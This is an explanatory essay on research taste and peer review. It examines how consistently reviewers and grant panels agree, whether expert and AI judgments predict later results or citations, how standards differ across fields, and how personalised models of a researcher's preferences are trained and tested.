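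ICLR collects separate scores for soundness. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether AI models can spot flawed research designs. It includes only papers whose reviewers gave similar soundness scores and whose average score was high or low. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also prevents the benchmark from showing how often reviewers agree about soundness.

### The best work and the worst

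At NeurIPS in 2021, the other committee overturned 15% of rejections and 51% of acceptances. This difference follows from the low acceptance rate, so it isn't evidence that committees agree better about bad papers than good ones. Random decisions would have overturned 23% of rejections and 77% of acceptances, and both of the real figures are about 35% lower than those.

In 2021, the two committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights", each about 3% of the papers they judged, and only three papers were on both lists. Some disagreement is expected, because it is hard to pick out such a small group with a noisy measurement. It is harder to explain why 26 of these 54 recommendations went to papers that the other committee rejected outright. That rejection rate, 48%, was close to the 51% for papers that one committee accepted without such a recommendation.

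Noise that was equal throughout the range would not produce this result. Suppose each committee ranks papers by a normally distributed score, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.55. This model reproduces the overall level of disagreement, but under it the other committee would reject only about 15 of the 54. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that highlights are also chosen for qualities such as interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than a score. If so, agreement was weakest on the decision that depended most on judging importance.

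Studies of grants also find less agreement when they leave out weak work. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes seven earlier studies that found intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.50. Several of these studies covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%, and analyses of the full range found higher agreement. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers gave the closest scores had the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.18, because its applications all received similar scores.

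### Why journal rankings are stable

Researchers in a field usually agree fairly well on which journals are best, even though individual reviewers' judgments may be noisy. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) base their training method on this contrast in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. Agreement within their human panels, including one of 48 journal editors and board members in management, was barely above chance (kappas of 0.03 to 0.05). Gong, Li and Zhou argue that institutions still sort work consistently by combining thousands of such judgments over decades, and they train models on institutional traces, the records of what a field published and in which tier of journal.

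A review process can misjudge many individual papers and still produce accepted and rejected groups that differ clearly in quality. In the simulation of ICLR 2027, 41% of the accepted papers fall outside the top 32% by quality, where quality means whatever reviewers' judgments have in common. Even so, the median accepted paper is better than 75% of submissions, while the median rejected paper is better than only 38%.

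Averages over many papers are even more stable, so a ranking of journals can be reliable even when it is poor at predicting which of two papers is better. Suppose papers in journal A are better on average than those in journal B by half a within-journal standard deviation. A random paper from A will then be better than a random paper from B only 64% of the time, but the average of 100 papers from A will almost always be higher than the average of 100 from B.

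Pooling reviewers' judgments does not remove mistakes that the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree perfectly because both select papers by counting each paper's references. Gong and colleagues favour a more optimistic reading, in which pooling cancels individual quirks and leaves a field's real knowledge of quality.

Prestige could be a shared error of this kind. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment at the WSDM 2017 conference in which reviewers who could see the authors' identities favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who could not. A journal ranking can also sustain itself when reviewers are unbiased. If researchers send their best work to the most prestigious journal, that journal could choose at random from its submissions and still publish better papers than its rivals. Its choices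 would then contain no information about which submissions were good.

*Publishing Without Journals* also recounts an older experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had published them. The journals rejected eight of the nine papers that went through review again, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". A journal that turns down most submissions would reject most of its own papers on a second reading even if it chose at random. The result is evidence of noise, but it doesn't show whether the journals' overall standing reflects quality.

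Gong and colleagues' labels make the two readings hard to separate. Experts assigned journals to tiers using the norms of tenure committees, and the researchers checked the tiers against citation figures and established journal lists in seven of the eight fields. The labels therefore partly reflect reputation. But the trained models can predict a paper's tier better than chance from a summary of its research question, without seeing the author or the journal. The tiers must then also reflect something about the content, although that could as easily be a fashionable topic or a familiar framing of the question as an important idea.

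Disagreement also has some value, which is lost when reviewers' decisions are pooled. Bornmann and colleagues cite the view that too much agreement means an editor has chosen reviewers who are too alike. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes may be better, because then no type of paper is always rejected. An unusual paper that one committee rejects could be accepted by the next, whereas a model trained on pooled decisions would reject it every time.

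## Do expert judgments predict which research turns out well?

Testing whether experts are accurate, rather than whether they agree with each other, requires comparing their judgments with a later outcome, such as an experimental result or a paper's citation count.

### Carrying out the ideas

The most direct test is to rate ideas, carry them out, and then rate the results. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, did the first part. They asked 49 language-processing researchers to each propose a new prompting method, meaning a way to word or structure the instructions given to an AI model. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. After all the proposals were put into one style, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from people.

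The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas (an average of 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84), but gave both about the same overall score (4.85 and 4.68). The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 researchers came up with theirs during the study. The reviewers had only proposals to read, and their overall scores correlated much more strongly with excitement (0.85) than with feasibility (0.10).

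For the second part, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Each spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

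| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. Their lead after execution is significant on every measure except novelty if each review counts as a separate observation, but not on any measure if each idea counts once. The second calculation is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent.

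Before the ideas were carried out, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One wrote that the paper's worth was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals had also promised more than anyone could deliver in three months. Reviewers liked one partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an AI judge, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers removed human studies from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas does not change the result.

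Execution might explain some of the difference. Researchers carrying out AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those carrying out human ideas. However, reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for code quality and keeping to the original plan.

Within each group, the early scores were poor predictors of which ideas would do best. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32. These samples are small, and a correlation of 0.16 among 19 ideas is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The reviewers also agreed only weakly with each other, which would make any real predictive ability harder to detect. The study therefore doesn't rule out that experts have some ability to predict which ideas will do best, but it does show that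 they can favour a whole class of ideas for qualities that disappear once the ideas are carried out. A learned judge trained on the early scores would have learned the same preference.

Language models can also rate research plans too highly. Ho and colleagues gave 12 models research plans without results, and on average the models approved 74% of the plans from papers that reviewers had found unsound.

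### Predicting which method will work

The scores in that study were reviewers' opinions, even after execution. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results instead. They collected pairs of methods tested in the same paper on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. The task was to pick the winner from descriptions of both methods, without results.

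Twenty-five language-processing researchers judged 45 pairs, five to a pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. Picking the best researcher on each topic raises accuracy to 60%, but Wen and colleagues could identify those people only by looking at the answers.

Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but most of this agreement is automatic because each expert's vote counts toward the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The experts seem to have shared only a little opinion beyond that, and what they shared didn't help them predict which method would do better. Mathematical complexity often misled them when the more complicated method turned out to be worse.

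Wen and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that searches the literature. The system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%). Its lead of seven pairs could be luck, but it also reached 77% on a full test set of 1,585 pairs, where GPT-4.1 without the training got about 52%. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training match or beat much larger general models.

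The evidence is weaker for unpublished ideas. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs built from the projects in the execution study. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

These results suggest that the outcomes of experiments are partly predictable and that experts, who spent nine minutes on each judgment, missed much of what could be predicted. But the experts were forecasting only performance, which is one of the things a researcher considers when choosing a project. Researchers may learn nothing from a method that wins on benchmarks, yet spend years studying a question raised by one that loses.

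### Grant scores and later citations

Grant panels judge whole projects, and far more of them. Studies of these panels usually measure a grant's success by the number of citations to the papers it produced. The best data cover more than 137,000 research grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2008. Among grants from the same year and review committee, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 20% fewer citations. Adjusting for the applicant's publications, experience, earlier grants and institution reduces this to 15%. Panels were therefore partly rewarding strong track records, but they also noticed something in the proposals that a CV would not have shown.

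Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, since the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant was above the median for citations and another below it, the first had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

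Both findings can be true because citations vary so much between grants. The average grant in the full data collected 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A difference of that size would benefit an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it helps little in choosing between two good proposals. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports the view that reviewers can usually find the top 20–30% of applications, but that finding the top 10% is impossible.

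Wang (2026) points out in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that studies of funded grants can't show whether reviewers are good at spotting hopeless projects, because every application has a score but only the funded ones have results. Wang avoided this problem by following 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, most of which still left a citation record. Because these papers were all rejected, the prestige of acceptance can't explain a link between their scores and their citations.

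Wang asked what would have happened if the conference had accepted 10% more papers. Choosing the rejected papers with the best average scores would have beaten a lottery by 6.6 percentile points in later citations. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after allowing for the average score, would have done no better than the lottery (−1.1 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 1.0). This favours pooling judgments over trusting a lone supporter. However, people who favour backing lone supporters usually hope to find rare breakthroughs, and Wang's averages do not show whether that approach would find more of them. The results cover only the 70% of papers whose citations Wang could trace.

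Even at the same conference, how well review scores predict success depends on how success is measured. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared ICLR review scores with a measure of disruptiveness, roughly how far a paper turns later research away from what came before. The correlation was practically zero, and rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3% against 9.5%). Review scores therefore give some indication of which papers will attract citations but, on this measure, do not help predict which will change a field's direction.

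### What citations miss

Citation counts and reviewers share some errors, most clearly a bias against novelty. In an experiment at a medical school, 142 faculty members evaluated 150 research proposals. Proposals that were one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, and doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* calls bias against innovative research the best-supported finding about how well grant review works, although its summary table grades that evidence as only suggestive. The reviewers of prompting ideas, by contrast, gave higher overall scores to ideas they found novel. Perhaps people like novelty more when no money depends on their answer, or perhaps an idea can sound novel without departing from earlier work.

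Early citation counts also underrate novel work. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured novelty by whether a paper cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but not in the first few years. Recognition can take decades, as it did for the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen that raised the puzzle of quantum entanglement.

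If novel work gets lower review scores and fewer early citations than it deserves, judging reviewers by early citations will make them look more accurate than they are. Prestige has a similar effect. A well-known author may get a kinder review and more citations than a lesser-known author would for the same paper, and the review will then appear to have predicted the citations. The adjustments in the NIH data remove some of this effect, but they can't remove the effect of reputation that publications and job titles don't capture.

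*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) uses the later impact of similar papers to score ideas that nobody has carried out. An AI model wrote 200 ideas, half of them with a tool for searching papers from before June 2023. A program looked for similar papers among 27,589 that appeared between June 2023 and December 2025. Each matching paper received up to 0.6 for citations, relative to the most cited paper in the pool, and 0.4 for appearing at a top conference. An idea received the score of its best match, or zero if nothing matched.

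Ideas written with the search tool had an average HindSight score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others, but an AI judge rated the two sets almost equally (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). Among the ideas written with the tool, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that sound novel. In one example, the judge gave a broad game-theoretic framework for AI alignment 8 out of 10, but the idea matched nothing.

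The conclusion is plausible, but HindSight is weak evidence for it. Ideas unlike other work match fewer papers, so the method itself produces some negative correlation between score and novelty. A brilliant idea that nobody pursued gets zero, as Jiang acknowledges. The score also depends heavily on conference prestige. The median idea written with the search tool scored 0.403, almost exactly the score for resembling a top-conference paper with hardly any citations. The model's training data also ran until December 2023, six months after the supposed cutoff, so it could have included some of the papers that the ideas seemed to match in advance. This could explain one of Jiang's successes, an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method released in August 2023.

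### Measuring a researcher's taste

Later impact can also be used to judge people. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *A Measure of Research Taste*, define taste as consistency in producing highly cited work. Their measure, CAP, covers the papers a researcher published in a five-year period and counts citations until two years after it ends. A paper adds one point if

C − A − P ≥ 0,

where C is the paper's citations, A its number of authors and P the number of papers the researcher published in the period. Every new paper therefore raises the bar for all the others. Suppose a researcher publishes ten papers, each with four authors and 30 citations. The bar is 14 citations, so all ten count and CAP is 10. If the same researcher also publishes 30 papers that nobody cites, the bar rises to 44 and CAP falls to 0.

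CAP rewards selectivity, which is part of taste. Among leading researchers, it correlates only weakly with the number of papers published (0.24), as intended, whereas the more common h-index correlates very strongly (0.87). Using it to measure taste also requires some large assumptions: that citations reflect impact, that impact shows within about seven years, and that a paper's success comes from the researcher's taste rather than skill, money, good collaborators or luck. Repeated success makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the researcher chose good projects or carried them out well. CAP also can't account for projects that the researcher wisely turned down.

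A field's popularity also affects CAP. All ten of the computer scientists with the highest CAP in 2020 worked in AI, which Koltun and Hafner attribute largely to the field's popularity. They accept that any citation-based measure has this limit. A researcher who showed taste, in the sense used here, by seeing early that AI would become important could get the same score as one who joined when it was already popular.

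### Beauty and truth in physics

Physics offers a stricter test than citations, since experiments can eventually show that an admired theory is wrong. Weinberg's horse-trainer comparison assumes that a physicist's sense of beauty has a good record. James McAllister's *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996) explains how it might come to have one. When theories with a property such as symmetry or a mechanism people can picture succeed, scientists gradually come to find that property beautiful, a process McAllister calls the aesthetic induction. On this account, taste summarizes past success, so it lags behind changes in which kinds of theories succeed.

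The lag is visible in scientific revolutions. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre but kept the circular motions that astronomers admired. Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, which offended the taste of the time, but astronomers accepted them because they predicted the planets' positions better. McAllister therefore considers Kepler's break more revolutionary than Copernicus's. Once an ugly theory has succeeded for long enough, scientists begin to find it beautiful.

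In *Lost in Math* (2018), Sabine Hossenfelder argues that a preference for beautiful theories has misled physicists. Many particle physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the new particles that supersymmetry predicts, partly because the theory would explain the mass of the Higgs boson without requiring large numbers to cancel almost exactly. They regarded such a cancellation as unnatural. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but none of the supersymmetric particles. Hossenfelder objects that physicists had come to treat their preference for naturalness as evidence, and that members of a community who share a preference will keep confirming it to one another.

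Examples of beautiful theories that turned out to be right don't show how often beauty predicts success. Physicists admire general relativity and Dirac's equation for the electron, and experiments have confirmed both. But Kepler's theory that the five regular solids set the spacing of the planets was also beautiful, and it was wrong. Judging beauty only by the theories that survived leaves out failures like Kepler's, just as judging grant reviewers only by the projects that got funded leaves out the ones they rejected.

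McAllister and Hossenfelder disagree less than they seem to, because the aesthetic induction needs a steady supply of experimental results to correct it, and Hossenfelder is writing about a field where such results have become rare and expensive. Their accounts still suggest different failures for a model trained on past taste. If McAllister is right, the model should do well while new work resembles old successes and badly when a field changes direction. A model trained on the preferences of astronomers before Kepler would have rated elliptical orbits poorly, and retraining would have helped only after astronomers had accepted them.

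If Hossenfelder is right, the model could be wrong even when nothing has changed. A model trained on particle physicists' preferences in 2000 would probably have rated supersymmetry highly, and adding the preferences of another thousand physicists from the same community would only have made it more confident. Training on experimental results, as Wen and colleagues did, would avoid this problem, but only in fields where results arrive soon enough to learn from.

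## How much does taste differ between fields and between researchers?

The particle physicists who admired supersymmetry shared a standard, but standards differ across disciplines. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how academics handle these differences when awarding funding. Her team interviewed members of twelve panels at five American fellowship competitions, which judged proposals in fields from economics to musicology. Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard (2004) explain in *What is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?* that the competitions suggested criteria such as significance and feasibility but did not define them or specify how much each should count.

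Panelists therefore filled in the meanings themselves. The team collected 217 remarks about what made a piece of work original and sorted them by the aspect that the speaker found new. Lamont and Guetzkow (2016), in *How Quality Is Recognized by Peer Review Panels*, give the shares for each group of disciplines, of which these are the largest:

| What was new | Humanities | History | Social sciences |
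|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 33% | 43% | 18% |
| Data | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Theory | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Topic | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Method | 4% | 8% | 27% |

A new approach here means a new question, angle or framing, such as a feminist reading of Albert Camus. The same label can also mean different things in different fields. "Data" usually meant numerical datasets to social scientists, archival documents to historians, and texts, paintings or music to humanities scholars.

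The differences between the groups are too large to be chance if the 217 remarks are independent, but the remarks came from about fifty people. The remarks also record what panelists said they valued, which can differ from what drives their choices. Some of what they valued was a quality of the applicant rather than the proposal. Guetzkow and colleagues found that panelists often treated originality as a sign of the applicant's authenticity and integrity.

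Disciplines that agree internally may do so for different reasons. History News Network's *How Do Historians Think?* quotes Lamont's finding that, of six disciplines, only economics matched history's level of consensus. Historians shared a sense of good craftsmanship, while economists shared a culture of mathematical formalism. *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009) reproduces an interview in which Lamont calls philosophy a "problem discipline" because philosophers do not think outsiders are qualified to evaluate their work.

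Talking openly about taste doesn't seem to make a field's reviewers disagree more. Lamont and Guetzkow report that science panels in Finland worried more than humanities panels about applying criteria consistently and setting personal taste aside. But the Austrian grant study by Mutz and colleagues, as Hesselberg and colleagues recount, found that reviewers agreed most in the humanities and least in the biosciences. In the Norwegian data, differences between research areas were modest.

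### Two cultures in one discipline

Similar divisions exist within disciplines. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers distinguishes mathematicians whose main aim is to solve problems from those whose main aim is to build and understand theories. Mathematicians can tell which group they belong to by whether they agree more that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or that the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. Most would see some truth in both statements, but few would agree with both equally. Michael Atiyah said that he had never started with any goal except understanding, while Paul Erdős left behind an enormous number of problems and comparatively little theory.

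Theory builders and problem solvers can mean different things when they call a theorem deep. Gowers writes that theory builders tend to use the word because a theorem's proof uses another significant theorem, which in turn uses another. A proof in combinatorics, the study of finite structures, may need almost no earlier theorems but still depend on general principles that nobody had thought of a generation ago, such as trying a random construction when a clever one is hard to find. Such a result looks shallow by the theory builder's test, but a problem solver can see a long chain of ideas behind it.

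Mathematicians can differ widely over how important a problem is. Gowers considered his favourite problem one of the major ones in combinatorics, yet was "almost embarrassed" to say so, because many mathematicians would see it as a puzzle. It concerns N points, with every two joined by a line coloured red or blue. By Ramsey's theorem, if N is large enough, some k of the points must have all their connecting lines in the same colour. For k = 3, six points are enough. In general, the smallest sufficient N lies between roughly 2^(k/2) and 4^k, and Gowers spent months trying to replace the 4 with a smaller number, which Marcelo Campos and three colleagues did in 2023. Gowers valued the problem because the existing proof looked only at small neighbourhoods of a few points, and he thought a better bound would probably need a new technique that used the whole network.

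Corfield's blog post *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2007), named after Gowers's essay, uses the distinction between problem solvers and theory builders to explain why Terence Tao's blog displays a different aesthetic from the one Corfield's fellow bloggers admire. Others doubt that the division is real. Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes the book *Mathematics without Apologies*, which argues that even Alexander Grothendieck and Robert Langlands, two of the most ambitious theory builders, were addressing specific old problems. Gowers would accept much of this, since his essay presents the two cultures as a useful oversimplification about priorities. He also argues from experience, without measurements. Pure and applied mathematicians gave nearly the same ranking when they compared proofs for explanatory value, but nobody has asked problem solvers and theory builders to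 rank the same open problems.

### Judging work close to one's own

Researchers have more carefully measured how people within a field score work near to and far from their own. The best evidence comes from the medical-school experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which also found a penalty for novelty. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale across the range of distances in the experiment.

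Evaluators gave higher scores on average to proposals further from their own area. Uncertainty alone wouldn't explain this, because it would make scores more scattered without raising the average, and favouring their own area would have the opposite effect. Boudreau and colleagues think that anyone can easily see a proposal's merits, but that mainly specialists see its flaws. Using only the closest experts would have moved proposals by more than 30 places on average in a ranking of 150, compared with about 50 for a random shuffle.

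In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) found the same pattern in 1,450 real grant reviews whose reviewers knew who the applicants were. Reviewers who considered themselves more expert gave harsher scores. This result is less secure than the experiment's because reviewers were not randomly assigned and 90% of them rated their expertise near the top of the scale.

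Two other results point the other way. Gallo and colleagues describe Li's (2015) analysis of the US National Institutes of Health, in which applicants did better when committee members had cited their work. But members may cite an applicant because of reputation or personal connections rather than a shared specialism. In *Community review*, a study of an open-science funding scheme, scores rose slightly with reviewers' expertise (a correlation of 0.1). But most of those reviewers were also competing applicants, who scored other projects lower and knew less about them, which alone could produce the correlation.

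Pairwise comparisons would remove the effect of a judge's general harshness, but not the effect of the judge's distance from a proposal's field. A judge who compares a proposal from their own area with one from outside it will still know more about the flaws of the familiar one.

### Beliefs, weights and criteria

The researchers in these examples disagree for different reasons. Some hold different beliefs about the facts, as when a specialist notices a flaw that an outsider misses. Others agree on the facts and care about the same qualities but weight them differently, as Alon's new student and ambitious laboratory head do with feasibility. Others use different criteria, as when a historian looks for a new approach and a social scientist for a new method. A single disagreement can combine these reasons. Someone who dismisses Gowers's problem might doubt that solving it would need a new technique,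 or might accept this but not care about new techniques in combinatorics.

Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response when training a learned judge. Evidence can settle a disagreement about facts, and pooling judgments cancels some of the mistakes. Evidence can't settle a difference in weights, but a model can learn separate weights for each person. If people use different criteria, adjusting the weights won't help, because the model lacks information about something some of them care about.

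One way to find out why two researchers choose different proposals is to have them score both proposals on every listed criterion before choosing. If their scores differ, they disagree about the facts. If their scores match but their choices differ, either they weigh the criteria differently or the list is missing something. If a researcher prefers a proposal that they scored lower on every criterion, no set of positive weights can explain the choice, so the list must be missing something.

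Written lists of criteria probably do leave things out. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models that saw only a text's scores on written criteria and automatic checks with models that could also learn from the text itself. The criteria and checks captured 61–85% of the predictable shared preference in peer review, creative writing and humour, and 74–92% in mathematics, depending on the task. However, the mathematics tasks included predicting votes on answers to questions, which differs from choosing research. The analysis covers only preferences that a group shares and does not separate personal taste from noise.

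### A model of one researcher's taste

Fan and colleagues tried to separate personal taste from shared judgment. They recruited seven researchers in quantum algorithms, each of whom made 15 comparisons for training and 10 for testing. An AI model scored every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity, which here means how well the proposal supports a claim to save computing resources. Personal weights turn these shared scores into a preference, and the full formula also includes conditional rules:

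U = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆ + α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Here x₁ to x₆ are the differences between proposals A and B on the six criteria, and w₁ to w₆ are the weights. Each φ represents a rule, and α is the rule's strength. In the simplest case, φ is 1 if the rule applies only to A, −1 if it applies only to B, and 0 otherwise. The system predicts A if U is positive. Everyone starts with the same pooled weights and rules, and the training comparisons then adjust the weights and can add personal rules.

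Rules can express preferences that fixed weights cannot. Suppose a researcher gives novelty a weight of 0.6 but distrusts novel methods that come without an error analysis, so a rule subtracts 1.5 for such methods. If A beats B by two points on novelty, ties on everything else and includes an error analysis, U is 1.2 and the probability of choosing A is 77%. Without the error analysis, U is −0.3 and the probability falls to 43%. To avoid basing rules on coincidences, the system accepts a personal rule only if it applies to at least five of the 15 comparisons, corrects at least one wrong prediction and makes no correct prediction wrong.

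The pooled part of the model comes from a method that Fan and colleagues call Privileged Hindsight Distillation. A "student" model scores proposals using only information available when they could have been written. A program then compares its answers with reference answers based on later evidence, including the finished results, follow-up work and citations. A "teacher" model receives the mistakes and the later evidence, then rewrites the student's written instructions. One revision reserved the top novelty score for a new basic technique or formal object and assigned a 2 to a new arrangement of known methods. The system discards any revision that reveals an outcome or fails to improve results on other proposals. The student is never retrained, and it receives no later evidence when in use.

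With this training, the student's average error on the criteria fell from 0.216 to 0.183 points, and its accuracy at predicting pooled preferences rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. The published figures suggest that the test had 30 pairs, so the student would have predicted five more correctly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the same process without hindsight did not improve these predictions. However, the pooled preferences came from three AI models, which saw the later evidence and voted on each pair. The test therefore shows that the student learned to anticipate better-informed AI models, but not whether it learned what quantum researchers collectively prefer.

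### What personalisation added

The full personalised system scored 0.693 on the seven researchers' test choices. The score is the share of choices predicted correctly, with choices the researcher felt sure about counting more. A prediction counts only if it stays the same when the proposals swap places. The pooled model scored 0.680 without using any comparisons from the researcher whose choices it was predicting. Adjusting the weights barely changed the score (0.679), so the whole gain came from personal rules.

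A gain of 0.013 is about one choice out of 70. Accuracy measured on 70 choices has a standard error of five or six percentage points, and although comparing two models on the same choices is more precise, a difference of one choice could easily be due to chance. Eight other methods of personalisation all scored lower than the pooled model, between 0.419 and 0.642. Some of those methods ask a language model to compare two proposals directly, so they lose points whenever the order of presentation changes the answer, which cannot happen with Fan and colleagues' formula. The choice of pooled model also mattered more than personalising it did.

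This is weak evidence that tastes are similar, because 15 comparisons may be too few to reveal a difference. Fan and colleagues also tested 50 simulated researchers, whom they had designed to trade off criteria differently. Even for these researchers, learning personal weights raised the score only from 0.592 to 0.606.

The average also hides large differences between individuals. Two of the researchers, U04 and U05, judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five of them:

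| Proposal A | Proposal B | U04 | U05 | Full model's predictions (U04, U05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue processing | Non-unitary dynamics | B | A | B, B |
| Optimal quantum simulation | Fourier-based simulation | A | B | A, B |
| Optimal quantum simulation | Circuit-efficient randomized methods | A | B | A, B |
| Linear matrix differential equations | Gibbs expectation | B | A | B, A |
| Quantum Hamiltonian Descent | Provably efficient algorithm | B | A | A, A |

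On each of these pairs, a pooled model must be wrong about one of the two researchers. Personal weights predicted both researchers' choices correctly on one pair, and weights with rules did so on three. Over all ten pairs, correct predictions rose from four to eight for U04 and fell from seven to six for U05. If these pairs were part of the main test, predictions for the other five researchers combined must have stayed as accurate as before or become slightly less accurate.

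It is harder to say how much of the conflict is taste. Nobody asked the researchers to repeat a comparison, so we can't tell a lasting preference from a passing mood. If two people had identical tastes but each chose according to them only 80% of the time, they would disagree on 32% of pairs, and on five or more out of ten about 19% of the time. Fan and colleagues also chose this case as an illustration, from up to 21 possible pairings of the seven researchers. The rules are some evidence of a lasting difference, since they came from other comparisons. The full model predicted that U04 and U05 would disagree on five pairs and was right about three of them.

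The system also can't distinguish between the kinds of disagreement, because the researchers did not score the proposals on the six criteria themselves. If U04 thought a method was less novel than the AI assessor did, the system would have to treat this belief as a personal weight or rule.

A study with far more data per person also found a large shared component in researchers' taste. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 AI-generated ideas, then trained a separate model on each person's ratings. On new requests, the first researcher's model correctly ordered 76.6% of that researcher's pairs, and the second researcher's model correctly ordered 74.7%. For the second researcher's pairs, their own model was correct 80.0% of the time and the other's 74.6%. Models trained on the ratings of three AI judges were much less accurate, at 54–67% for one researcher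 and 46–62% for the other. The two people's ratings therefore resembled each other more than either person's resembled the AI judges', although the AI-trained models also received different input. Two people are too few to represent a field, and Gu and colleagues ran their pilot with PhD students from their own laboratory.

### A trial with 20 researchers

Fan and colleagues then built their system into a website for exploring research proposals and tested it with 20 researchers in quantum research, computer science, statistics and medicine. They compared it with the same underlying language model given the researcher's full history in its prompt. Both systems ranked the same proposals. Where they disagreed, the website displayed their picks side by side in random order, without showing which system had made each pick. A proposal scored 0 if the researcher ignored it, 1 if they inspected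 it, 2 if they refined it and 3 if they adopted it.

The personalised system's picks won 68.4% of the pairs in which the two scores differed, but their average advantage over all pairs was only 0.125 points. Unless the losses were by larger margins than the wins, at least two-thirds of the pairs were ties. Researchers gave little feedback, and none supplied more than twelve usable preferences.

The trial shows that an explicit model of a person's taste can be more useful than a list of their past choices in a prompt. It did not test whether personal taste works better than pooled taste, because both systems were personalised and nobody saw a ranking from the pooled model alone. Clicking on a proposal, or even adopting it, is also weak evidence of how well the research would have turned out.

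## How much disagreement can training tolerate?

Labels from researchers who often disagree can be good enough to train on, because a learned judge draws on many labels and random errors tend to cancel. The judge needs more labels when each one is noisier, and the agreement rate between raters can help estimate that noise.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair of proposals has a majority view, the choice most of the field would make, and that each rater independently matches it with probability p. As with the mathematicians who compared proofs, two raters then agree at the rate

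a = p² + (1 − p)².

This rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². If raters do better than chance, then

p = ½(1 + √(2a − 1)).

The agreement rates below come from the AI safety proposals of Baig and colleagues: first impressions, confident judgments after discussion, and the final benchmark.

| Agreement (a) | Chance that a rater matches the majority view (p) | Labels needed for each noise-free label |
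|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.62 | 17 |
| 68% | 0.80 | 2.8 |
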